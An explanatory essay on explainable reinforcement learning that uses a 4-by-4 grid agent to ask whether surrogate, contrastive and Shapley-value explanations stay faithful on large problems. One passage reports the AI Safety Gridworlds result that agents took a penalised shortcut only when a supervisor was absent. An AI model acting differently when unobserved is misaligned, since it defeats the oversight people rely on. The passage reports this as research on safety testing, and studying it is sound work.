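# Do explanations that are exact for a small reinforcement-learning agent stay faithful when the problem is large?

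## What is explained, and what it means for the explanation to be faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number that scores the result. It then faces a new situation and must act again. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behavior to increase its total score. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari games and to control robots, and developers use the same method to fine-tune language models.

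In most of these systems a neural network chooses the actions, and reading its thousands or millions of adjustable numbers tells a person very little about why the agent turned left. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain such choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in the field. Some of its methods started on very simple problems. SILVER, which fits simple models to an agent's behavior, worked on CartPole and MountainCar, two textbook control exercises, before *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extended it to Atari games. On a small enough problem, a researcher can compare an explanation with the agent in every situation that can arise. Nobody can do that in an Atari game, so a perfect record on the small problem doesn't show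 whether the same kind of explanation is still true of the agent on the large one.

### The agent and its problem

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it with five parts:

- S, the state space, is the set of all situations the agent can be in. Each situation is a state, and features, such as a position or a speed, describe it.
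- A is the set of actions.
- T, the transition function, gives the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.
- R, the reward function, gives the number that the agent receives for a step.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts next to an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, π. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, so π(s) is simply an action; a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward that the agent collects in it is the return:

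return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its value when γ is 0.9, and for its full value when γ is 1. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent's decisions matter.

When there are few states, the policy fits in a table with one action per state. Large or continuous state spaces make exact storage impossible, as Milani and colleagues point out, so most agents use a neural network to approximate the table. A larger state space therefore creates the need for an explanation and also removes the easiest way to check one, which is to compare it with the table.

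### A grid with sixteen states

An agent on a grid of n columns and n rows illustrates the definitions. Columns x and rows y are numbered from 0, starting at the bottom left, and the goal is in the top-right corner. The agent has two actions, Up and Right. It moves Right if x is less than y, and Up otherwise. The episode ends at the goal, so the agent doesn't act there, but when cells are counted by action, the goal counts as Up. Each move gives a reward of -1, there is no discounting, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

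For n = 4 the whole policy fits in a table:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | Right | Right | Right | Up (goal) |
| y = 2 | Right | Right | Up | Up |
| y = 1 | Right | Up | Up | Up |
| y = 0 | Up | Up | Up | Up |

The agent's rule assigns Up to ten of the 16 states and Right to the other six. From the bottom-left corner, the agent alternates between Up and Right along the diagonal and reaches the goal in six moves, for a return of −6. Unlike most real agents, this one has a written rule that is known in advance, so an explanation can be right or wrong about why the agent acts as well as about what it does.

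### Surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the agent, so that a person can study it instead of the network. The usual method is to let the agent act, record each state with the action it took there, and fit the simpler model to those pairs. Saulières, who searched for papers up to 2024, counted 34 works on surrogate policies, and in half of them the surrogate was a decision tree. A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on the features. Each route through it ends at a leaf, which holds one action, and the number of leaves measures the tree's size.

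For the 4-by-4 grid, a tree that tests x and y separately can begin by asking whether x is less than 2. One more test on each side (is x less than 1? is x less than 3?) isolates the columns. In columns 0, 1 and 2 a single test on y then settles the action, and column 3 needs none. The result has seven leaves:

| Column | Row | Action | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | y = 0 | Up | 1 |
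| x = 0 | y = 1 to 3 | Right | 3 |
| x = 1 | y = 0 or 1 | Up | 2 |
| x = 1 | y = 2 or 3 | Right | 2 |
| x = 2 | y = 0 to 2 | Up | 3 |
| x = 2 | y = 3 | Right | 1 |
| x = 3 | any | Up | 4 |

The leaves cover all 16 states and give the agent's action in each, so the tree is exact, but it is longer than the rule it reproduces. A tree that tests the two features together ("is x less than y?") needs only two leaves on a grid of any size, while this tree tests them separately and needs more leaves as the grid grows.

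When a surrogate is used to explain a network, the network still chooses the actions. As Milani and colleagues put it, what the reader inspects is "still the approximated model, not the original policy." A readable policy is simple enough to inspect and chooses the actions itself, so the reader inspects the policy that acts.

### Contrastive explanations

The other kind of explanation answers a narrower question, why one thing happened rather than another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies research on human explanation to machines, gives the example of a woman, Elizabeth, who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative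 the questioner had in mind.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the fact is usually the action it chose, and any action it did not choose can be the foil, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which covers agents that reason from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, also requires that the agent could have done the foil instead. People often don't state the foil, in which case the method combines the answers for every valid one. A foil can also be a whole course of behavior. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) had a user ask a grid agent why it went up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. Their method answers by comparing the expected consequences of the two policies.

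Suppose someone asks why the agent on the 4-by-4 grid goes Up rather than Right in cell (3, 1), at the right-hand edge. Up leads to (3, 2) and then to the goal, for two moves and a return of −2. Right runs into the wall and leaves the agent in (3, 1), where its own rule then takes it Up twice, for a return of −3. The exact answer is that Right would waste one move. This answer requires no estimates because each move has a certain result and both futures are short enough to write out.

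In cell (1, 1), the agent reaches the goal in four moves whichever way it goes first, so "because Up is quicker" would be a false explanation of why it goes Up. It goes Up because its rule is to do so whenever x is not less than y. A comparison of consequences can correctly show the tie without giving the reason for the choice.

### Two measures of agreement

For a surrogate, the usual test is to count how often it picks the agent's action. Write m(s) = 1 if the surrogate and the agent choose the same action in state s, and m(s) = 0 if they do not. All-state fidelity gives every state equal weight:

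all-state fidelity = (1 / |S|) × Σ m(s), summed over every state s in S

Here |S| is the number of states. Visited-state fidelity weights each state by d(s), the share of its time that the agent spends there while acting:

visited-state fidelity = Σ d(s) × m(s), summed over every state s in S

*On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) defines a quantity closely related to d, the "visitation distribution" over pairs of states and actions. If the agent never enters a state, d is zero for that state, and the state contributes nothing to the sum.

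On the grid, the seven-leaf tree scores 100% on both measures. A one-leaf tree that always outputs Up agrees with the agent in ten of the 16 states, or 62.5%. An episode from the bottom-left corner passes through seven cells, counting the goal, and the one-leaf tree agrees with the agent in four of them, or 57%.

Researchers can estimate visited-state fidelity without listing every state by recording the states an agent visits during play and measuring how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. For the Atari game MsPacman, Qian and Zhao sampled states from 1,000 episodes per training algorithm. *ReShap* (2026) also reports fidelity as action agreement, for three types of surrogate on agents from three training algorithms. For one of those algorithms, the recorded play in each of two Atari games contained only one distinct action. A surrogate with a single leaf would match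 such a record perfectly, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the agent's behavior was.

Fidelity can legitimately be measured over different sets of states, and these generally give different numbers. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, defined fidelity as one minus the expected disagreement and asked which states the expectation should cover. The obvious default is the agent's own states. Another option is to let the surrogate act and use the states it reaches, which will differ because one different action can lead to places the agent would never have gone. A third is to use states of special interest, such as those where a mistake has serious consequences.

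Bewley also warned against judging a surrogate by its return. On the grid, a policy that goes Up to the top row and then Right earns the same return as the agent from every cell, but its action differs from the agent's in three of them. A surrogate that outperforms the agent is even worse as an explanation, because it hides weaknesses that an explanation should reveal.

Counting matching actions only makes sense when actions are discrete. If the action is a steering angle, two policies will almost never agree exactly, so *ORCAID* (2026), a method for continuous actions, measures the mean squared error between them instead. Both measures are cases of a more general definition. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) define the fidelity of an interpretable policy as a distance between it and the opaque policy. They also found no consensus in the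 field on how to measure explainability.

### Actions and reasons

A perfect score on either measure shows that the surrogate does what the agent does. A faithful explanation must also be right about why the agent does it, and it is easy to produce one that only sounds right. Milani and colleagues (2022) cautioned against after-the-fact rationalizations, which can raise a user's trust even when they have no connection to the agent's decision process. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is growing now that language models write the explanations, because a fluent model can turn a noisy measurement into a confident but false account.

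Two policies can take the same actions for different reasons, and this difference can be measured. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate a single optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They compared the networks' behavior exactly, using a model checker, which is software that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each outcome is. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically, and with these the taxi was certain to finish. They then ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each would shift a network's output. The rankings differed among these 82 networks. For one network, fuel ranked second and the taxi's x position third, while for another the order was reversed.

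Those rankings come from an explanation method that has its own problems, so on their own they are weak evidence that the networks had different reasons. A longer task gave stronger evidence. The researchers took five policies that were all certain to complete five jobs and tested them on seven. One still always succeeded, two always failed, and the other two had success rates of 94% and 17.6%. The five policies had evidently learned different things, even though they agreed in every state the original task could reach.

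The grid has the same ambiguity. A second agent could compare x with the smaller of y and 3. On the 4-by-4 grid y never exceeds 3, so the two agents act alike in all 16 states and the seven-leaf tree is an exact surrogate for both. On a 5-by-5 grid they act differently in cell (3, 4), next to the goal. The first agent moves Right and reaches the goal, while the second keeps moving Up into the wall forever because 3 is not less than 3.

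Kim and colleagues test a claim about reasons by treating it as a prediction: if a feature drives the decision, changing that feature should change the decision. Suppose an explanation claims that the agent moves Right in cell (0, 2) because it is in the leftmost column, where three of the four cells get Right. If we put the agent in (1, 2), it still moves Right, so being in the leftmost column did not decide the move. Tests of this kind are far stronger than asking whether an explanation is convincing, but they still cannot tell the two grid agents apart, because every edit that stays within the 16 states gives the same result for both. To separate them, a researcher would have to go outside the 16 states or look at how each agent computes its choice.

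Two current definitions of faithfulness differ here. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's internal reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) requires that the explanation help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, which is easier to observe. Both papers are about language models, but the distinction also applies to other agents. The rule "Right if x is less than y" meets the predictive definition for both grid agents as long as the related inputs are cells of the 4-by-4 grid, but it accurately describes only the first agent's internal reasoning.

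### What "large" can mean

A problem can grow in several ways, and an explanation may stay faithful under one kind of growth but not another. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, and several of them are ways a problem can be large.

The plainest measure of a problem's size is its number of states. A 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 states, but the same two features and two actions as the 4-by-4 grid. The trip from corner to corner grows from six moves to 198, so here the horizon grows with the number of states. The horizon can also grow without adding states. If the agent on the 4-by-4 grid had to start again from the bottom left each time it reached the goal, 50 laps would take 300 moves through the same seven cells. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention online advertising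 and drug therapy as cases where the reward horizon can run to months.

Each new feature multiplies the number of possible combinations, so more features usually mean many more states. Adding 40 lamps to the grid, each on or off, raises the number of states from 16 to more than 17 trillion. If the agent ignores the lamps, the seven-leaf tree remains exact. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a policy is, but a better guide to how hard it is to audit, since an auditor who doesn't already know that the lamps are irrelevant can't find out by trying every combination. Real agents tend to have more features than a grid, and less obvious ones. In Qian and Zhao's work, a neural network compresses four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers, and the surrogate has to work with those.

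With more actions, a surrogate can be wrong in more ways and a questioner can ask about more foils. Adding Left and Down to the grid gives every "why Up?" three possible foils instead of one. MsPacman has nine actions, so there are eight foils in each state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the relations between actions also matter, because millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones.

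Finally, the agent may receive an observation that depends on the state but does not fully reveal it, a setting called a partially observable Markov decision process. A robot usually cannot measure the wear in its joints, and a recommender system cannot observe what its users are thinking. If the grid agent's sensor reported x but not y, all four cells in column 1 would look the same, although the agent's rule is to go Up in two of them and Right in the other two. The agent would have to remember its earlier moves to follow this rule, and a surrogate that used only the current observation could not be exact, however many leaves it had.

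### What has to survive the change of size

For the 4-by-4 grid, the tree is exact and has seven leaves, the fidelity scores come from a complete count, and the contrastive answer requires no guessing. The question is which of these properties must hold in a larger problem, which may hold, and which nobody can check.

Some exactness results follow from the definitions. If the policy is deterministic, the number of states is finite and the features tell the states apart, then an exact decision tree exists at any problem size, because it could have one leaf for every state. A surrogate that matches the agent in all states also matches it in the visited ones.

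Other properties hold on the grid because of facts that may not be true of a larger problem. An exact tree may be too long to read. A surrogate that agrees with the agent everywhere the agent has been may disagree elsewhere. The consequences of a foil are certain when each action has one known result, but in most problems they have to be simulated, and the simulation can be wrong. An explanation can also be true without being useful to the reader.

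Other claims are proved by checking every state. On the grid, all-state fidelity requires checking only 16 states, and computers can check many more. The full model of the taxi problem that Gross and colleagues used has 72,064 states, and their method checks a policy exactly by following only the states the policy can reach. Listing every state is not possible with Atari frames. A claim that a surrogate matches the agent in every state then needs a mathematical argument about the agent itself, and without one it is an extrapolation from the sampled states. Claims about the agent's reasons are harder to prove, because even on the grid the complete list of 16 states and actions fits two agents that follow different rules.

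## The case that results on small problems carry over

A method that has passed every check on a grid may deserve some trust on larger problems too. Researchers who work on small problems offer three reasons: they know the true answer only on those problems, the definitions of their methods don't depend on problem size, and a small problem lets them change one thing at a time.

### A known answer to check against

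To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need something true to compare it with. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) acknowledge that they can validate accuracy only in small domains, where they can compute the true values. In a large problem, researchers have to rely on samples, or on whether the explanation makes sense to them.

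Whether an explanation makes sense can be a weak test of whether it is correct. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) scored how much each feature contributed to the return of an agent driving a simulated taxi. They accidentally swapped the scores for the taxi's x and y positions, yet still gave a sensible-sounding account of why y mattered more than x. A follow-up paper corrected the error two years later. The taxi's features have only 500 possible combinations of values, so anyone who doubts the scores can recompute them.

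### Definitions that don't depend on size

A Markov decision process (MDP) can have any number of states, and the formula for all-state fidelity is the same for 16 states as for 16 billion. The same is true of contrastive methods that compare the expected consequences of two policies. Beechey and colleagues illustrate their own method with very simple examples, but they write that the arguments "are valid for any MDP". On this view, a larger problem makes an explanation harder to compute without changing what it means.

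### One change at a time

A small problem also makes it easier to tell what caused a result. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of grids, none larger than 10 by 10, to test whether agents behave safely. They argued that such simple settings limit confounding factors. In one grid, the short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor's presence is random in each episode, and nothing else changes between episodes. Both of the agents they trained learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent, so the cause was the supervisor's absence. In a real warehouse, the same behavior could have many possible causes.

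The equivalent for explanations is to add lamps to the 4-by-4 grid without changing the agent's rule. If the explanation gets worse, the extra features caused it.

### Describing a policy in words

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers a co-worker's questions about a robot. The system uses yes-or-no tests on a state, called predicates, each paired with a phrase such as "I am in the top row." It records what the controller does and labels each state with the predicates that are true there. To answer "when do you do X?", it collects the states in which the controller does X and looks for a short combination of predicates that is true in those states and no others. The answer is the matching phrases, joined by "and," "or" and "not."

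On the 4-by-4 grid, the quality of the answer depends on the predicates. If one of them is "I am above the diagonal" (x is less than y), that phrase alone is an exact answer to "when do you go Right?" If the only predicates are the four edges of the grid, the best answer is "when I am in the left column but not the bottom row, or in the top row but not the right column." This covers five of the six cells where the agent goes Right. It misses (1, 2) because all four predicates are false both there and in (1, 1), where the agent goes Up, so no combination of them can separate the two cells.

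Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on a grid delivery task, cart-pole and an inspection robot. The controllers included hand-written conditional logic, a table learned by reinforcement learning, and a deep neural network. The same procedure worked with each type of controller, which supports the argument from general definitions. But Hayes and Shah also warned about combinatorial growth. Ten predicates can label states in 1,024 ways, and 40 can label them in more than a trillion.

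### Sharing out the credit among features

The taxi scores came from Shapley values, a method with a firmer mathematical basis. Shapley values date from 1953 and divide the result of a cooperative game among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can form a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit for a successful vote, including the party with two seats.

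To explain an agent, the players are the features of the current state. Let F be the set of features and v(C) the result when only the features in the subset C are known. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ], summed over every subset C that leaves out i

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the result when feature i becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. Shapley proved that only this way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving no credit to a feature that never changes the result.

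What the credit means depends on the choice of v. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behavior, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. For behavior, v(C) is the probability of the chosen action, averaged over the states the agent visits that have the same known features as the current one. For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent uses probabilities averaged in this way to choose its action in the current state and follows its usual policy everywhere else.

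Take the grid agent's choice of Up in cell (1, 1). On its way from the bottom-left corner to the goal, the agent acts in six cells and goes Up in three of them:

| Features known | Probability of Up | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | −4 |
| x only | 0.5 | −4 |
| y only | 0.5 | −4 |
| both | 1 | −4 |

Knowing both coordinates is enough to determine the action, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it, so x and y each get 0.25 of the credit for the behavior. Both get zero credit for the outcome because the agent needs four moves whichever way it goes first. These numbers are correct, and they distinguish what led to the action from what it achieved. They would be the same for the second grid agent, which compares x with the smaller of y and 3. Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values don't reveal the internal reasoning behind an agent's choices.

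### What approximation costs

The exact calculation needs a value for every subset of features, and each value is an average over states, so the work grows with 2 to the power of the number of features, multiplied by the number of states. The 4-by-4 grid has two features and 16 states, which gives 4 × 16, or 64. Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives roughly 11 billion. Beechey and colleagues put this at the limit of feasible exact computation. Even there, only the Shapley sum is exact, because they estimated the expected returns from simulated games and, in the 2023 paper, the frequency of each state from the agent's play.

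Beechey and Şimşek also trained neural networks to estimate these values. One network sees states with some features hidden and estimates v(C) for behavior, and another learns the credits from those estimates. For outcomes, a further network between these two estimates returns. They tested the networks on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute the true values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at each stage. Networks that learned from another network's estimates were less accurate than networks that learned from exact values, so errors accumulate from one network to the next.

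The largest version of Mastermind that Beechey and Şimşek tried has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, too many for anyone to compute the true values. They instead reported whether training stabilized, which it did in all ten runs. They say this doesn't measure accuracy. A network can fit another network's estimates perfectly even when those estimates are wrong. They also showed the credits for one board position, where recent guesses got most of the credit and unused rows got none. That fits a sensible strategy, but it doesn't prove the credits are accurate, since the swapped taxi scores had also seemed sensible.

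The method has been proven to recover the exact values for problems of any size. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent those values and that training finds the best possible solution, which real training does not guarantee. It also covers only states that the agent visits.

Their measurements of computing requirements in Hypercube, a grid with any number of dimensions, varied the number of states and the number of features separately. The training needed to reach a fixed loss rose steadily with the number of states and hardly changed with the number of features. In the large Mastermind games, however, the network that estimates v(C) needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates whether there were 43 million states or 280 billion. These counts have different stopping points, a fixed loss in Hypercube and the end of improvement in Mastermind. The nearly constant Mastermind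 count is encouraging about the amount of computing needed, but it doesn't show that the networks were equally accurate at every size.

### Failing small and passing small

Leike and colleagues also argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world, where the task is harder and testing is more complicated. Their tests covered safe behavior and left out interpretability because it was difficult to specify as a grid, but the reasoning extends to explanations.

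Before Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper, researchers had computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, which is its estimate of future return, including for agents that handle emergencies in power grids. Beechey and colleagues tried this on a grid of six cells where the best move is always North. In one cell, the y position received a score of −0.5, although the agent would go North and earn the same return without knowing y. The scores describe how y changes the prediction. Reading them as the effect of y on performance is wrong even on six cells, so there is no reason to trust that reading on a power grid.

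A method that works on a small problem won't necessarily work on a large one. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove that there are none, and that their grids leave out every difficulty that comes from complexity. Passing a small test is still some evidence that a method will be faithful on a large problem. That evidence is stronger when the test rules out more of the unfaithful methods, and very weak when nearly every method passes. Suppose that 30 of 100 methods would be faithful on a large problem and that all 30 pass the small test. If 20 of the other 70 fail it, 80 methods pass and only 37.5% of them are faithful on the large problem. If 60 fail it, 40 methods pass and 75% of them are faithful.

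A failure on a small problem should also be interpreted carefully, because it may come from the setup rather than the method. Leike and colleagues had to do a lot of tuning before their agents earned high rewards even on these small grids.

Another weakness of the argument from general definitions is that a definition can still apply to a large problem when its exact values take too long to compute. If the grid has 40 lamps that each switch on and off at random, the definition gives every lamp a credit of exactly zero, but computing that from the formula would take about 8 × 10²⁵ steps. In practice a reader would get an approximation, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

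### Better features and better samples

A more moderate version of the view, which is easier to defend, is that the idea behind an explanation carries over to large problems once researchers improve the features it uses and the way they sample states.

Beechey and colleagues held roughly this view in 2023. They expected their explanations to be hard to interpret with thousands of features, as in robotics or vision, and suggested giving credit to groups of features instead. On the grid with 40 lamps, grouping the features into position and lamps would reduce the number of subsets from more than four trillion to four. Position would correctly get all the credit for going Up in (1, 1) and the lamps none, but the explanation would no longer separate x from y. Someone also has to know which features belong together, just as someone has to think of "above the diagonal" before Hayes and Shah's system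 can use it.

On sampling, they pointed out that a good agent usually visits only a small part of a large state space, so researchers may not need exact frequencies for all of it. They also criticized the common shortcut of filling in hidden features independently of the known ones. On the grid, this can combine the x of one visited cell with the y of another and produce (2, 0), a cell outside the agent's usual route.

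Some evidence suggests that better sampling helps. In the 53-state Mastermind game, Beechey and Şimşek replaced the network that estimates v(C) with a single sampled state each time. This halved the total training time, and the result was as accurate as training on exact values. The technique samples from recorded states that match the current one on the known features. Such matches are easy to find when each feature has a few possible values, but two recorded speeds or joint angles will almost never be identical. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge and suggest training another model to fill the gaps, which would add a new source of error.

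## The case that small examples hide scaling failures

Critics of small demonstrations argue that the main ways an explanation can go wrong on a large problem barely arise on a small one. If so, a method can pass a test on a small problem even if it would be unfaithful on a large one.

### Quantities that start near zero

The argument is that some quantities make an explanation worse as they grow, but on a tiny problem they are zero or too small to matter. Good and bad methods therefore both pass a test that small, so passing it can't distinguish them.

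Five quantities behave this way:

| Quantity | On the 4-by-4 grid | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the explanation | Seven leaves | More distinctions that affect the action |
| Unchecked states | None of 16 | More states than anyone can list |
| Errors that add up | None, over at most six moves | An imperfect surrogate and a longer horizon |
| Error in the simulated alternative | None, because each move has one certain result | Uncertain results, or a learned model of the environment |
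| The reader's effort | One short table | Longer explanations and less familiar features |

Small examples can hide how quickly an explanation grows. Suppose one method produces a line for each yes-or-no feature, while another produces a line for each combination of their values. With two features, the explanations are two and four lines long, and few readers would care which one they got. With 40 features, one is 40 lines long and the other is more than a trillion. Short examples can also hide how errors accumulate. A surrogate with an independent 1% chance of a wrong move on each move gets through six moves without a mistake 94% of the time, but through 198 moves only 14% of the time.

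In the earlier example, all 100 methods would pass a test like this, so the share of faithful methods would stay at 30%.

### What researchers have tested on

*Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 studies, most from 2019. Sixteen used video games, five used grid worlds and four used robotics. Only six tried their method on more than one example, and each of those stayed within one domain, for instance by using several games. The review lists toy examples among the field's main limitations and describes all 25 studies as effectively toy examples.

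Wells and Bednarz also report that researchers usually chose small examples to avoid a combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as states and actions are added. If researchers keep a problem small because their method would struggle with a larger one, its success there is weak evidence of how it scales. One method in the review, Verily, checks an agent's behavior in every possible state. Its queries took over 40 seconds on networking problems, and they note that its scalability was still untested. Another method learned to produce explanations from people who said aloud why they made each move in the game Frogger. Collecting such explanations would be arduous in a larger game.

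A toy example can still be large, though. The video games in the review include Atari games and StarCraft II, which have too many states to list. Wells and Bednarz seem to use "toy" to mean narrow and far from practical use.

A later review, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), covered 189 studies, nearly all published between 2017 and 2022, and also found that many used toy environments or games. An appendix lists the environments that each study used. In a rough count of its 187 or so entries, about 31 include a grid world and about 40 include a small control exercise such as CartPole or Lunar Lander. Allowing for overlap, about a third include at least one of these. About 35 include a standard collection of Atari games. The label "grid world" doesn't indicate how large the grid was.

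Researchers have rarely tried surrogates on Atari games. Of the 34 entries on surrogates in Bekkemoen's appendix, 13 include a small control task and only four include an Atari game. Many of the others involve driving, traffic lights, health records or docking a ship. The methods closest to contrastive explanation, which explain a trained agent by its expected outcomes, have seven entries. Three of the seven include a grid world, and two of those use only a grid world.

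About half of the entries that use the Atari collection are for methods that mark which parts of the screen influence the agent. Atari games are as large as critics ask for, but unlike a small grid, they have no known answer to check the marked screens against. The most informative studies would follow one method from small problems to large ones, and a few come close. For example, Bekkemoen lists six test problems, ranging from MountainCar to StarCraft II, for a causal method that Madumal and colleagues published in 2020.

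Saulières covers more papers but sorts them by what they explain and how, not by where researchers tested them. Some newer work has moved to larger problems. For example, SILVER has been extended to Atari games, and Beechey and Şimşek use large Mastermind games.

Even researchers who recognize the scaling problem may not test for it. Van der Waa and colleagues criticized Hayes and Shah's system because its overview of predicates and actions becomes too large to follow in larger problems. But they illustrated their own method on one small grid with a forest, some traps and a monster, and surveyed 82 people about explanations for that grid.

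The reports from their own method could grow in the same way. The method simulates the agent's next n steps, translates each step into predicates, and reports the situations and outcomes the agent will meet, so a longer simulation with more predicates can produce a longer report. It can shorten the report by giving only the differences between the agent's route and the foil's, but a test on a single small grid can't show how well this works on a larger problem. This doesn't make their criticism of Hayes and Shah wrong.

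### The precedent of micro-worlds

Researchers had a similar dispute about artificial intelligence in the 1970s. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss colored blocks on a computer screen in English and obey commands such as "pick up the pyramid and put it on the big red cube" (The Universe of Discourse, *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds*, 2026). Researchers called a closed setting like this a micro-world. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of the field, recalled that researchers had hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books said that small early successes had led to overconfidence.

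The most consequential criticism came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who surveyed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. This is the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge as that store grows. Lighthill noted that existing robots operated only in something like a chessboard or a tabletop world of blocks. He thought programs could feasibly learn to recognize spoken words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. British academics and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

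McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that a heuristic is usually a device for reducing it. He defended small domains as experiments, and quoted a Soviet computer scientist who called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used in genetics. Experiments with chess programs showed that their mistakes usually came from failing to examine a line of play at all, whereas the first programmers had assumed that a program's skill lay mainly in how it scored positions. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* makes a similar case for the blocks world, describing it as better suited than puzzles or games to the researchers' work on language and common sense.

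McCarthy also criticized his own side, writing that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without studying the mechanism behind it. Similarly, a demonstration on one grid shows that a method can produce an explanation, but studying when and why the method fails would tell us much more about larger problems.

Explainable reinforcement learning resembles the work Lighthill reviewed in at least two ways. Combinations multiply in both, and people supply much of the knowledge that makes the small example work. Lighthill observed that automation had succeeded only where programmers built in a large amount of detailed knowledge about the problem. Hayes and Shah's predicates are knowledge of this kind.

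The parallel with SHRDLU fails because its successors would have had to act intelligently in a larger world, while an explanation method starts with an agent that already does. Bekkemoen notes that such agents have outperformed people at Go, chess and Atari games. Researchers can give the agent any state they are able to construct and compare its action with the surrogate's, so they can find many failures at full size. Explanations of single decisions also don't have to cover the whole policy.

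The history also shows that pessimism can go too far. Lighthill wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared completely out of reach, and that large spending on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been wasted. Computers now routinely recognize both. Their methods are very different from those of the 1970s, so he may have been right about the methods he saw, but he was wrong to think the problems themselves were out of reach.

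### Weak evidence in both directions

If good and bad methods both pass a small test, passing it is not evidence that a method will succeed or fail on large problems. To conclude that a method will fail, critics must also show that the harmful quantity grows for that method, and by enough to matter. It does grow for a method that writes a line for every combination of features, but not for the two-leaf tree that tests whether x is less than y. The seven-leaf tree grows with the grid but has the same perfect score on the 4-by-4 grid as the two-leaf tree, so we can tell them apart by looking at how they work but not by their scores.

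Researchers can also measure a method at several sizes, since one size can't show a rate of growth. A trend across sizes is better evidence than passing a test at one size, but it can still fail to hold at larger sizes. Suppose an agent on the grid compares x with the smaller of y and 99. It behaves exactly like the original agent on all 97 grid sizes from 4-by-4 to 100-by-100, then gets stuck on the 101-by-101 grid.

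Critics can make the opposite mistake by always predicting failure at the next size up, which success at the current size can't refute. To make the prediction testable, they need to specify the quantity they expect to cause the failure, what makes it grow, and roughly where failure should begin.

A small problem can expose some of the hidden failures. Repeated laps of the 4-by-4 grid let errors add up while all 16 states remain easy to check. If moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, a foil's consequences would become uncertain without any added states. In van der Waa and colleagues' grid, for example, each move usually has its intended result but can have another. A small test can therefore be demanding in one respect, but it can't show how two kinds of growth interact, such as a long horizon in a problem with too many states to check.

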